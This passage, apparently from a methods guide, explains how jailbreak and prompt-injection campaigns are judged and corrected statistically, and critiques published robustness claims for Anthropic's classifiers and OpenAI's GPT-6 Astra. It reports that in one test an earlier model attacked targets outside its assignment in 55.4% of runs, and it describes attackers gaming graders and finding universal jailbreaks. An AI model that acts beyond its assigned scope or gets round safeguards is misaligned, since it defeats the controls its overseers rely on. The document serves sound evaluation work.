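Blinding annotators takes little effort and removes an obvious source of bias. For *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on web agents, annotators received the runs in random order without learning which agent had produced them. They labelled each run independently, then discussed disagreements until they reached a consensus. A consensus can reflect the most confident person's view, which is one reason to keep the initial labels.

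The number of reviewers needed per example depends on the question. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* describes simulations by Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, based on five sets of real ratings. Having a few people rate each of many examples worked best for comparing models against a majority verdict, while capturing the range of opinion usually took more than ten raters per example. If the shop can collect 1,000 ratings, it should therefore have two people read each of 500 transcripts to count leaks, but 20 people read each of 50 to find out how many customers would take offence at the assistant's jokes.

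### Small teams and large pools

Two colleagues who have tested the shop assistant together for a year may agree on nearly every transcript without having written down what counts as a leak. They can discuss an unusual case in a minute and notice details that an outsider would miss. A large pool of freelancers with a ten-page standard will probably agree less, at least at first, and the reported kappa will be lower.

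The large pool may still give the more accurate rate, because people who trained each other are more likely to make the same mistakes. If three reviewers each misjudge 10% of transcripts and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong on only 2.8%. If all three misjudge the same 10%, the majority is wrong on 10%, and adding reviewers who share the misunderstanding won't help.

A written standard lets outsiders read the rule and relabel the transcripts under a better one, but it doesn't prevent shared errors, because 50 reviewers can all faithfully apply a bad rule. With a very small team, *What Counts as Attack Success?* sensibly treats its human labels as one explicit reference and not as the truth. One of the researchers assigned all the labels, using a criterion written after a pilot.

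A small team can find out how much of its standard is unwritten by asking several people who have never worked with the team to judge a sample of transcripts using only the written standard. If the newcomers disagree with one another, the written standard is probably too vague. If they agree among themselves but not with the team, the team is probably applying a rule it hasn't written down.

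## Automated judges and corrected success rates

Large campaigns use automated judges for most verdicts and have people check a sample, because human review is too slow. The 2025 agent challenge produced about 1.8 million attempts. At one minute per attempt, a single reviewer would need 30,000 hours, or about 17 years of full-time work. Attack programs that revise their attacks after each failure also need a verdict within seconds.

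### What the judges look at

The simplest judge searches the reply for phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry" and counts a success if it finds none. This costs almost nothing and gives the same result every time, but it doesn't check whether the reply is harmful, so a joke or a garbled reply counts as a success. A widely used list of 37 phrases includes "cannot" and "never", so if the shop assistant disclosed a stranger's address and added that the parcel cannot be left with a neighbour, the judge would record a refusal.

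A safety classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to classify text as safe or unsafe. Its developer chooses the categories, which may not match the campaign's goals. For example, OpenAI's Moderation classifier has no category for misinformation.

A general-purpose language model can instead judge the reply against a written rubric. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, GPT-5.4 mini gives each reply three scores, for how fully it complies, whether it addresses the attacker's request, and how many of a list of harmful details it contains. An attempt succeeds only if all three scores reach their thresholds. Other campaigns combine the verdicts of several models. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of planted instructions for AI agents, compared a committee of models with a single small model, GPT-4o mini, on 219 human-labelled transcripts. The committee recognised 95% of the successful attacks, while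 the single model recognised 60%.

When the target is an agent, a program can check what the agent did, as in GreyZone's search of outgoing emails for customer data. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), a study of defences for agents, counts an attack as successful only if the record of the agent's actions shows the intended effect, so merely reading a malicious file doesn't count. Such checks avoid most arguments about wording, but they find only the effects the programmer anticipated. For example, a search for customers' addresses would miss an address that the agent had written backwards.

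### Eight judges on the same replies

*What Counts as Attack Success?* examined how much the choice of judge matters. Of the 76 papers in its review, 66 reported an attack success rate. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. To judge success, 39 papers used classifiers, 35 used language models, 14 used refusal phrases and 13 used human labels, with some using more than one method.

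The researchers then ran eight judges from this literature on the same replies. To get the replies, they took the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a public test set, and used two attacks on two small open models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct. The attacks were Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the computed-string attack, and refusal-direction ablation, which alters a model's internal activity so that it rarely refuses. One researcher labelled all 1,040 replies to the first attack without seeing the judges' verdicts and found 48 successes.

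| Judge | Success rate, Llama 2 | Success rate, Llama 3 | Missed successes | False successes | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | | | |
| Refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 | 0.69 |
| Llama Guard 3 (classifier) | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 | 0.79 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 | 0.65 |
| OpenAI Moderation (classifier) | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o, scale of 1 to 5, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 | 0.65 |
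| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o, scale of 0 to 10, criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 | 0.81 |

All eight judges rejected 918 of the replies and accepted ten. They disagreed only on the other 112, but those contained 39 of the 48 successes.

A plausible overall success rate is poor evidence that a judge works, because the judge's errors can cancel out. GPT-4o with the scale of 1 to 5 missed 16 successes and counted 16 failures as successes, so its overall rate of 4.6% was exactly right even though a third of the successes it recorded were false. OpenAI Moderation's overall rate was only one percentage point too high, but 45 of the 58 successes it recorded were false.

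The success rate also depends on the cutoff. The researchers counted a score of 3 or more out of 5 as a success, which gave a rate of 4.6%. Some papers count only a 5, and with that cutoff the same scores would have given a rate of 1.3%.

The human labels show no clear difference between the two models. OpenAI Moderation made Llama 3 look more than twice as vulnerable as Llama 2, while the HarmBench classifier made it look less than half as vulnerable. The OpenAI Moderation gap arose because it counted as successful attacks 34 Llama 3 replies that the human annotator had rejected. The phrase list classed 32 of these as refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The HarmBench gap arose because the classifier missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on Llama 3, 14 of which were requests for misinformation, such as fake news. Given the number of comparisons, the HarmBench gap could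 be due to chance, but the OpenAI Moderation gap probably isn't.

With every judge, the measured success rate of refusal-direction ablation was 58 to 91 percentage points higher than that of the other attack. Even a crude judge can detect a difference that large. A comparison between two systems that both resist nearly every attack depends much more on the judge.

The ranking of the judges may not hold elsewhere. The single annotator couldn't always tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was false. The models date from 2023 and 2024, all the requests were in English, and Llama Guard ran without its usual list of hazard categories. The four GPT-4o prompts also differed in several ways, so the written criteria may not be the reason for the highest kappa.

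### How judging errors change the rate

Let α be the true success rate, TPR the judge's true positive rate and FPR its false positive rate. Chouldechova and colleagues add the expected shares of true and false successes to get the rate that the campaign should record on average:

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Suppose attackers make 100,000 attempts on the shop assistant and 0.5% of them really succeed. The judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%. It marks 450 of the 500 real successes and 995 of the 99,500 failures as successes, so the campaign records 1,445 successes, a rate of 1.4%. The judge was right about 99% of the attempts, but about 69% of the recorded successes are false, because there are 199 failures for every real success and even a small FPR therefore adds many false successes.

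When the true success rate α is high, the judge underestimates it instead. If 60% of attempts succeeded, the measured rate with the same judge would be 54.4%, because missed successes would outnumber false ones. The two kinds of error cancel when α equals FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR), which is 9.1% for this judge. The judge makes robust systems look worse and weak ones look better, so it understates the difference between them.

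False successes also weaken claims about single goals. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges' verdicts with human ratings and found that, for some attacks, one attempt accepted by the judge is weak evidence that the attack worked, especially when the attack makes many tries and needs only one success. If 69% of accepted attempts are false and the errors are independent, about eight accepted attempts at a goal are needed for a 95% chance that at least one is real. If the judge keeps making the same mistake about that goal, even eight may not be enough. A person can find out faster by reading one or two of the transcripts.

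### Correcting the rate

If the judge's error rates are known, solving the equation for α gives the true rate:

α = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the shop, this is (1.445% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), or 0.5%. Epidemiologists have used this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges.

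The organisers have to estimate the error rates from human labels. Suppose reviewers label 300 failed attempts and find that the judge wrongly accepted three of them. The estimated FPR is 1%, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%. With an FPR of 0.2%, the corrected success rate is 1.4%. With an FPR of 2.9%, the formula gives an impossible rate of −1.7%, which means the judge's errors alone could account for every recorded success. The true rate could be anywhere from zero to 1.4%.

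Lee and colleagues provide an interval that also accounts for uncertainty in the TPR and the observed rate. If reviewers had also labelled 50 real successes and the judge had accepted 45, that interval would run from zero to about 1.6%. More attempts wouldn't narrow it much, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from estimating the FPR on only 300 labelled failures. Estimating it to within 0.2 percentage points would take about 9,500 labelled failures.

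The TPR matters much less here. Changing it from 80% to 100% lowers the corrected rate only from 0.56% to 0.45%. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing the labelling budget between successes and failures. For this judge, the rule gives about 22 labelled failures per labelled success.

The correction may not be worth making. If reviewers labelled a random sample of the attempts, the share of real successes in that sample would already be an estimate of α. For the shop, the corrected rate would have about 2.6 times the variance of that share, so the organisers would do better to use the reviewers' labels alone. Lee and colleagues tested seven language-model judges on human votes about which of two chatbot replies was better. None was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to have a lower variance than an estimate from human labels alone, although one judge was accurate enough on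 another benchmark.

### When the judge errs more on one system

Two equally safe systems can appear unequal if the judge's error rates differ between them. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on both systems succeed half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The expected rates are nevertheless 46% for system A and 60% for system B. Those figures imply the following error rates:

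| | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | True rate | Expected observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 76% | 16% | 80% | 50% | 46% |
| System B | 90% | 30% | 80% | 50% | 60% |

The judge's accuracy is the same for both systems, so publishing it for each wouldn't reveal the problem. A larger campaign would only make the false difference look more certain.

A judge's error rates can differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two kinds of judge often counted Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely as harmful, a mistake they rarely made with other models. Error rates can also vary by subject. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, the judge missed 33% of real successes in biology but 11% in cybersecurity, with no false successes in either. If attacks in both subjects worked 60% of the time, the judge would record 40% for biology and 53% for cybersecurity.

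Measuring the judge's errors on one system and using them to correct the results for all systems requires fewer labels, but it can preserve or even enlarge a false difference between them. Suppose a new version of the shop assistant has the same true success rate as the old one, 0.5%, but writes longer refusals that raise the judge's FPR from 1% to 2%. The recorded rates are 1.4% for the old version and 2.4% for the new one. Correcting both with the old version's error rates gives 0.5% and 1.6%, so the new version now looks more than three times as vulnerable.

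Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme case in exam data. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of labels put Gemma 33 points behind, and the 95% interval excluded any lead for Gemma.

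The correction divides by TPR − FPR, a measure of judge quality called Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts successes and failures equally often. Dividing by a small J magnifies any mistake in the assumed error rates. In the biology test, J was about 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's, so the judge accepted Gemma's wrong answers almost as often as the right ones.

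Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference in J between models, all with intervals. A large difference is a clear warning that the comparison may be unsound, but a small one doesn't guarantee that it is sound. In mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate and the interval for the difference in J included zero. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, and the interval for that gap excluded zero.

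### Combining human labels with automated verdicts

A method called prediction-powered inference avoids estimating the TPR and FPR. It measures the judge's average error on a sample of the same attempts and subtracts that error from the judge's overall rate. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, set out the method and compare it with the older correction. For the shop's 100,000 attempts, it would work as follows:

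1. Run the judge on every attempt. It accepts 1.445%.
2. Draw 1,000 attempts at random and have people label them without seeing the judge's verdicts.
3. Give each labelled attempt an error score: +1 if the judge accepted a failure, −1 if it rejected a success, and 0 if it was right.
4. Average the scores. If reviewers find ten false successes and one missed success, the average error is (10 − 1) / 1,000, or 0.9%.
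5. Subtract the average error from the judge's rate. The corrected rate is 1.445% − 0.9%, or about 0.55%.

The method is unbiased however bad the judge is, provided that the human labels are right and the sample is random. However, a bad judge makes the result less precise. A refined version, PPI++, uses a weight, λ, that depends on how informative the judge is:

corrected rate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the other attempts − judge's rate in the sample)

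If λ is 0, the formula ignores the judge. If it is 1, the formula gives the same result as the five steps, apart from a negligible difference in which attempts the judge's overall rate includes. The best λ for the shop is about 0.3. Using the variance formulas in Chen and colleagues, the approximate 95% margins with 1,000 random human labels are:

| Method | Margin around a true rate of 0.5% |
|---|---|
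| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±0.71 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±0.64 points |
| Human labels alone | ±0.44 points |
| PPI++ | ±0.37 points |

Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples, and the results in the table are consistent with this. But when successes are this rare, basic prediction-powered inference is worse than using human labels alone, and PPI++ is only slightly better. The main problem is again the random sample, because only about five of the 1,000 attempts are real successes.

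The two corrections also differ in which labels they can use. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction stays valid if successes are more common among the labelled attempts than in the campaign, as long as the judge's TPR and FPR are the same in both. Prediction-powered inference does not stay valid in that case, so old labels from an easier target could bias its estimate. A campaign that logs every attempt can avoid this bias by drawing a separate labelled sample for each system from its own log.

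### Choosing what people should read

The organisers could have people read only the attempts that the judge accepted, which would remove false successes but would not find missed ones. Reading a random sample of the rejected attempts can find missed successes in principle, but in the shop only 50 of the 98,555 rejected attempts, about one in 2,000, are real successes.

A second, more lenient check helps to narrow the search. For the shop, it could be a program that flags any rejected attempt in which part of a customer's address appears in the assistant's output. Suppose it flags 2,000 attempts. The organisers could then divide the 1,000 human labels among three groups and draw at random within each:

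| Group | Attempts | Labelled | Real successes found | Estimated successes in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepted | 1,445 | 200 | 62 | 448 |
| Judge rejected, second check flagged | 2,000 | 200 | 4 | 40 |
| Neither accepted nor flagged | 96,555 | 600 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated total is 488 successes, a rate of 0.49%. This estimate weights each label by the number of attempts it represents, about seven in the top row and 161 in the bottom row. Without weighting, the 66 successes among 1,000 labels would give a rate of 6.6%.

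The sampling error from the two upper groups is about ±0.09 percentage points, far less than with any of the methods that used a purely random sample. The bottom group adds more uncertainty. With no successes among 600 labelled attempts, the 95% upper bound on its real success rate is 0.5%, which would mean about 480 more successes and double the estimate. Only a random sample of the attempts that no automated check flagged can limit how many successes the checks all missed. Organisers therefore shouldn't spend the whole budget on suspicious cases, even though most discoveries will come from them.

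*INFUSE* uses a similar mixture. Of its 219 labelled transcripts, 119 came from a random sample spread proportionally over models, defences and attacks. The other 100 came from cases where members of the judging committee disagreed. Checking disagreements is a good way to find errors, but it misses mistakes that all the judges share, so the random sample is also necessary. Since nearly half of the transcripts were chosen from disputed cases, the 95% and 60% recognition rates describe the judges' performance on the whole benchmark only if the calculation weighted the two samples to correct for this.

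*Defense-as-Skill* audited equal numbers of accepted and rejected attempts. In the final evaluation, the judge agreed with the human check in 98% of cases, and every error was a failed attempt that the judge had accepted as a success. Accepted attempts made up half of the sample, so about 4% of them were false successes. The audit found no missed successes, but the judge may still miss some, as the paper warns. If an audit of 100 rejected attempts finds only failures, for example, up to 3% of all rejected attempts could still be successes. In a campaign with a recorded success rate of 1%, the judge could then have missed about three times as many successes as it found.

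The same kind of sampling makes the published error rates in *AI Security Leaderboard* easy to misread. The judge missed 23.6% of the real successes in the labelled sample and wrongly accepted 2.3% of the failures. The researchers had balanced 400 of the attempts between accepted and rejected ones, and all 400 came from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two weaker models in that sample. After a second review, 58 of the 206 rejected attempts on these models, or 28%, turned out to be real successes. At that rate, if the judge had accepted only 10% of all attempts on them, it would have missed about 72% of the successes.

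The sample provides even less information about the two more robust models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Reviewers initially found no successes on Claude and five on GPT-5.5, all of which the judge had rejected. The second review must have overturned all five, because the highest final miss rate for any model is Gemini's 24.7%. The sample therefore contains no confirmed success on either model and gives no estimate of how often the judge would recognise one.

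A strict judge suits the leaderboard's main purpose of showing that certain attacks work reliably. The leaderboard calls an attack universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of the requests in a subject. Given the published error rates, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests for the judge to be expected to record success on 75%. False successes are therefore unlikely to get an attack labelled universal, but the judge could easily miss a universal attack that works on 90% of requests.

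In their second review, the researchers relabelled all 84 cases in which the first human label and the judge disagreed. Reviewers didn't know the original label or the judge's verdict, which was a good precaution. They changed 18 labels, all to match the judge's verdict, and agreement between the judge and the human labels rose from 86% to 89%. But agreement could only rise or stay the same, because the researchers didn't relabel any of the 516 cases in which the person and the judge had agreed. If both had made the same mistake, it stayed in the data. Relabelling a random sample of those cases in the same blind review would have shown how common such mistakes were.

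## Published safety claims and the tests that followed

Once the attempts have been judged, the developer has to describe the result, and later tests can show whether that description was overstated. The best-documented case is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, because the company has published several rounds of attacks on them. The classifiers are separate models that read users' messages to Claude and Claude's replies and block dangerous information. Anthropic trained them on examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.

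### The invited programme

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a programme in which invited attackers looked for a universal jailbreak in a prototype. Anthropic invited 405 of the 800 people who applied. An estimated 183 took an active part, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Participants received a description of the system's architecture and tried to make it answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic paid up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of the questions the attack got the system to answer.

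A language model graded the answers. An answer counted if it scored at least half as many points for relevant detail as the average answer from a model without safeguards. None of the 113 reports contained ten such answers, though nine contained more than six. When answers had to be as detailed as those from the model without safeguards, no report contained more than five that counted.

Anthropic's headline figure of "over 3,000 hours" is conservative. The best estimate from usage logs was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, although the researchers calibrated it with participants' own reports, which may be too high. If the chance of success per hour was constant, 4,720 hours without a universal jailbreak give a 95% upper bound of one per 1,600 hours. If we count people instead of hours, 183 failures give a corresponding upper bound of 1.6% on the chance that another such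 person would succeed. A few hundred more attackers could therefore easily have included someone who succeeded.

One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. The researchers traced it to a mistake in the surrounding software, which let through up to 128 more tokens (word fragments) after the classifier had flagged a reply, and they didn't count the report. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure the strength of the classifiers. But a criminal wouldn't care which component failed, so for a claim about the whole system, the report should arguably have counted as a success.

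### The public demonstration

In its announcement *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic invited anyone to attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 3 to 10 February 2025. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh days.

| | Invited programme | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Participants counted | 183 | 339 |
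| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Period | Two months | One week |
| Questions | Ten, on four kinds of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | Usually one retry, after learning which answers had passed | Automated grader during the attack |
| Answered every question | No report | Four participants |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, and one borderline case |

Anthropic's figure of 339 is the number of people who passed the first question. It apparently excludes those who tried but never got that far, and there may have been many of them.

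Anthropic had redesigned the classifiers by the time of the demonstration. The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, which made it unusable as a product. Sharma and colleagues then expanded the list of harmless content, adjusted the thresholds and used a smaller model. The new version raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's announcement doesn't say which version the demonstration used, but it was probably the new one, since both focused on chemical weapons.

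These results don't show that the redesign weakened the system. The rate of one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours is well below the upper bound from the invited programme. If the prototype had been as hard to break as the demonstration system, the invited attackers would have had about a 28% chance of finding none. The topic, questions, feedback, attackers and rewards had also changed, with Anthropic announcing prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day of the demonstration.

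The count of one also depends on Anthropic's judgement that the jailbreaks of two of the four successful participants didn't meet the contest's criteria for a universal one. Its announcement doesn't explain why. The borderline participant had to give the model parts of the answer to the last question. The automated grader caused fewer problems. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and Anthropic found that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome on a second grading.

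### What the first result supported

The invited programme supported a narrow claim. About 183 selected people had two months and a good financial incentive to attack a prototype that refused nearly half of ordinary traffic, and none submitted an attack that got half-detailed answers to all ten questions. This was evidence that such an attack was hard to find, but it did not show that none existed. When Anthropic opened the demonstration, it warned that the classifiers might not stop every universal jailbreak.

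Sharma and colleagues concluded that defending against universal jailbreaks while keeping a system practical to deploy is "tractable". However, human red-teamers had attacked only a prototype that was impractical to deploy, and the practical version had been tested only automatically. It blocked over 95% of the generated attacks, and no single way of transforming the questions got all ten answered. The researchers took this as a sign that the new classifiers also protected against universal jailbreaks. In the later demonstration, people found a universal jailbreak in less than a week. If the demonstration used the same classifiers, the automated tests had missed this kind of attack.

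The paper's evidence for robustness came from one system and its evidence for practicality from a different one. Still, "tractable" is a modest claim, and a system that withstands hundreds of attackers for five days is much better than one that is broken in ten minutes.

While the demonstration was running, the software developer Simon Willison objected to its goal, arguing on his weblog that an attack that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues published such partial results, showing that between four and just over 30 reports per question contained a half-detailed answer.

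They concentrated on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice needs reliable help with nearly all of them. If an attacker had a 60% chance of getting a usable answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of completing all ten would be 0.6%. This argument is sound for a novice with no other source of information, but much weaker for a trained chemist who needs help with only two steps. Willison's objection is a good one for that second threat model.

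Attackers achieved some of the partial results by exploiting the grader rather than by getting past the classifiers. Some submitted very long answers that earned points through volume. Others reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, but the answer still earned points. The nine reports with more than six passing answers therefore probably overstate how much useful information attackers obtained.

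### Four later systems

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) reports attacks on a system of the 2025 type and on three successors. The first successor, the exchange classifier, reads each reply together with the user's message. The two-stage system screens all traffic with a classifier that needs little compute and passes suspicious conversations to a better one. The production system replaces the low-compute classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on the guarded model's internal activity.

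A "high-risk vulnerability" was an attack that got at least half-detailed answers to more than five of eight questions, while a universal jailbreak had to get answers to all eight. Some of the nine best reports from the invited programme might have met the high-risk threshold too.

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 type | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
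| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

The attackers reported that they took an average of 27 hours to find each of the four universal jailbreaks in the first row. This average doesn't include time spent by people who found nothing.

The zero for the two-stage system comes from a bug-bounty programme, in which Anthropic pays outsiders for the weaknesses they report. Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks in that system, with substantial effort and automated tools. This comparison is clearer than the events of 2025 because the system was the same and only the attackers and their methods differed. The bounty was a large test, with 569,000 queries, but it measured only what its participants could find.

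The production system's zero is weaker evidence of robustness than it appears. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it, less than half the time spent on the public demonstration. Even if it were no harder to break than the demonstration system, there would be a 63% chance of a zero. Cunningham and colleagues report that it showed the strongest robustness of any system they evaluated, and the recorded rates support this. But if the production system and the 2025 type were equally easy to break per query, there would still be about a 15% chance that the production system accounted for at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities.

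The evidence is stronger for the three successors combined. They had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older type, and a gap that large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. That calculation treats the vulnerabilities as independent, but one person may have found several. Anthropic had also changed the questions and the rewards before testing the two-stage system.

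A successful attack doesn't always give the attacker full use of the model. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions under two attacks. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one attack and to 49% with the other. A success criterion that requires half the normal detail allows for some of this loss, but it doesn't test whether the remaining details are correct.

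### OpenAI's claims about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, called the model "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company based this claim on offline tests and on "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing and remediation", but the overview doesn't include the number of testers, attempts or hours.

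OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that used a fixed set of prompts that attack programs had written to beat earlier GPT models. Astra refused far more of these prompts than the earlier models did, but OpenAI points out that the earlier models' low scores are to be expected.

Such a test can exaggerate the improvement. Suppose the old and new versions of the shop assistant each have 100 weaknesses, but only 20 in common. Attacks built from the old version's weaknesses would succeed 100% of the time against the old version and 20% against the new one, although the two are equally vulnerable. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attack program that it hadn't used in training Astra. This is a good check against memorised attacks, but it doesn't remove the bias from aiming at the older models. In a separate post, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in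 its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. If those requests were also aimed at older models, this difference may be exaggerated too.

Another test avoids much of this problem by using attackers that adapt to the model's answers over several turns. OpenAI plots how often the model withstands all n attempts, which is the right measure for a persistent attacker. Astra also did better than earlier models on this test. Both tests measured the model alone, without the filters that protect the released product.

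The card reports an internal and an external test of indirect prompt injection, which can be roughly compared. In OpenAI's own test, Astra withstood 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23%, so successful attacks fell by a factor of 18. Gray Swan tested a version of Astra with safeguards on 1,810 selected attacks from its competitions. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5%, against 27.0% for Sol. If every attempt had the same chance of success, the rate per attempt would be 0.6% for Astra and 2.1% for Sol, which differ by a factor of only 3.5.

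The scenarios and scoring differ, so the two factors should not be expected to match. But OpenAI used GPT-Red, its automated attacker, both to generate attacks for Astra's training and to run the internal test, so some of the 18-fold improvement may be specific to that kind of attack. The external test used attacks from competitions held before Astra's release, so an attacker who could adapt to Astra might well achieve a success rate above 8.5%.

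On 9 September, OpenAI amended the card's section on alignment, which covers whether the model respects restrictions. OpenAI warns in the amended text that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". In one test, OpenAI gave the model very hard hacking tasks and left two tempting targets outside the assignment. Sol attacked them in 55.4% of runs at its highest effort and Astra in none. OpenAI notes that Astra's result is limited evidence about other tasks because the test involved only two planted targets. A similar warning would have been useful beside the robustness claim in the overview.

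### How four claims compare

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the launch post for a comparison by the nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates an attacker's costs even for models in which testing found no universal jailbreak. In July 2026, FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four models and estimated how much an attacker using its toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. The estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

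| | Cunningham and colleagues | OpenAI, overview | OpenAI, Gray Swan test | FAR.AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Bounty participants | Internal and external; numbers not stated | Replayed competition attacks | Automated toolkit |
| Attempts | 198,000 | Not stated | 1,810 attacks | Several hundred thousand prompts on four models |
| Time or cost | 1,736 hours | Not stated | Not stated | Over $14,000 for the two strongest |
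| System | Production classifiers | Astra; configuration not stated | Astra checkpoint with safeguards | Four commercial models |
| Judge | Language model with a rubric | Not stated | Not stated beside the result | Language model |
| Conclusion | No universal jailbreak found | "Significantly more robust" | 8.5% within 15 attempts | "Not a certificate of safety" |

FAR.AI's conclusion is the most careful of the four. It gives a cost, which is more informative than a bare zero, and FAR.AI makes clear in its post that the figure applies only to its own toolkit. FAR.AI also reports that, for some models, an expert attacker found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. Another reason for caution is that the judge could easily miss a universal jailbreak, as the last section explained. Since the UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, one probably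 exists for these two models as well.

### Whether people attacked the released system

Even a carefully worded conclusion can be about a system that nobody uses. The prototype tested in the invited programme never became a product. The production classifiers are closer to a system in use, because Anthropic guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 with them. For Astra, Gray Swan tested a "checkpoint", a saved version of the model, and OpenAI doesn't say beside the result whether it was identical to the released version. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, received several checkpoints, including one without the usual refusals. Tests of that checkpoint can show what the model knows, but not what a customer could get from it.

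Developers also reuse safeguards across models. Anthropic states on its Transparency Hub that it released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same chemical and biological protections as Claude Opus 5. An earlier red-team result for the shared safeguards is relevant evidence, but it may not fully apply to another model. If the protections include a probe like the one in the production classifiers, they depend partly on each model's internal activity.

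Settings can matter as much as versions. The networking company Cisco, which sells security products for AI, reports that the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast was 45 percentage points lower when its reasoning mode was on. The model and the test were otherwise the same. If a report gave only the model's name, readers could not tell which result applied to them.

### The chance of a break within one attempt

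Repeating a test on every new model partly solves the problem of outdated results. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* does this with questions that the company keeps private to keep them out of training data. By early December 2026, it had results for 54 models on the misuse of chemical weapons knowledge. GPT-6.2 Astra was already among them, eleven weeks after the release of the model described in OpenAI's September card.

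The main figure for each model is the "chance of a break within one attempt". For chemical misuse, this was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. These figures suit a comparison of models under one procedure. They don't show what happens when an attacker keeps trying. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the rates would grow as follows:

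| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 13% | 76% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 21% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 44% | 99.7% |

The real figures could be very different, because the chance of success varies between requests. If Neon always failed on 5.7% of requests and never on the rest, more attempts wouldn't raise its rate, and Astra's could exceed it. So the ranking after one attempt may not hold for a persistent attacker. For the prompt-injection results in the Astra card, Gray Swan calculated the chance of success within one, ten and 15 attempts. The same three figures would make the tracker's misuse results much more informative.

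Readers also need to know what counts as an attempt. The tracker's front page lists both single messages and longer conversations among the misuse tests but doesn't define an attempt. Success rates can differ widely between the two. In Cisco's tests, the success rate against GPT-5.4 was 2.7% for single messages and 24.7% for conversations, but the rate against Amazon's Nova Lite was 35 percentage points lower for conversations.

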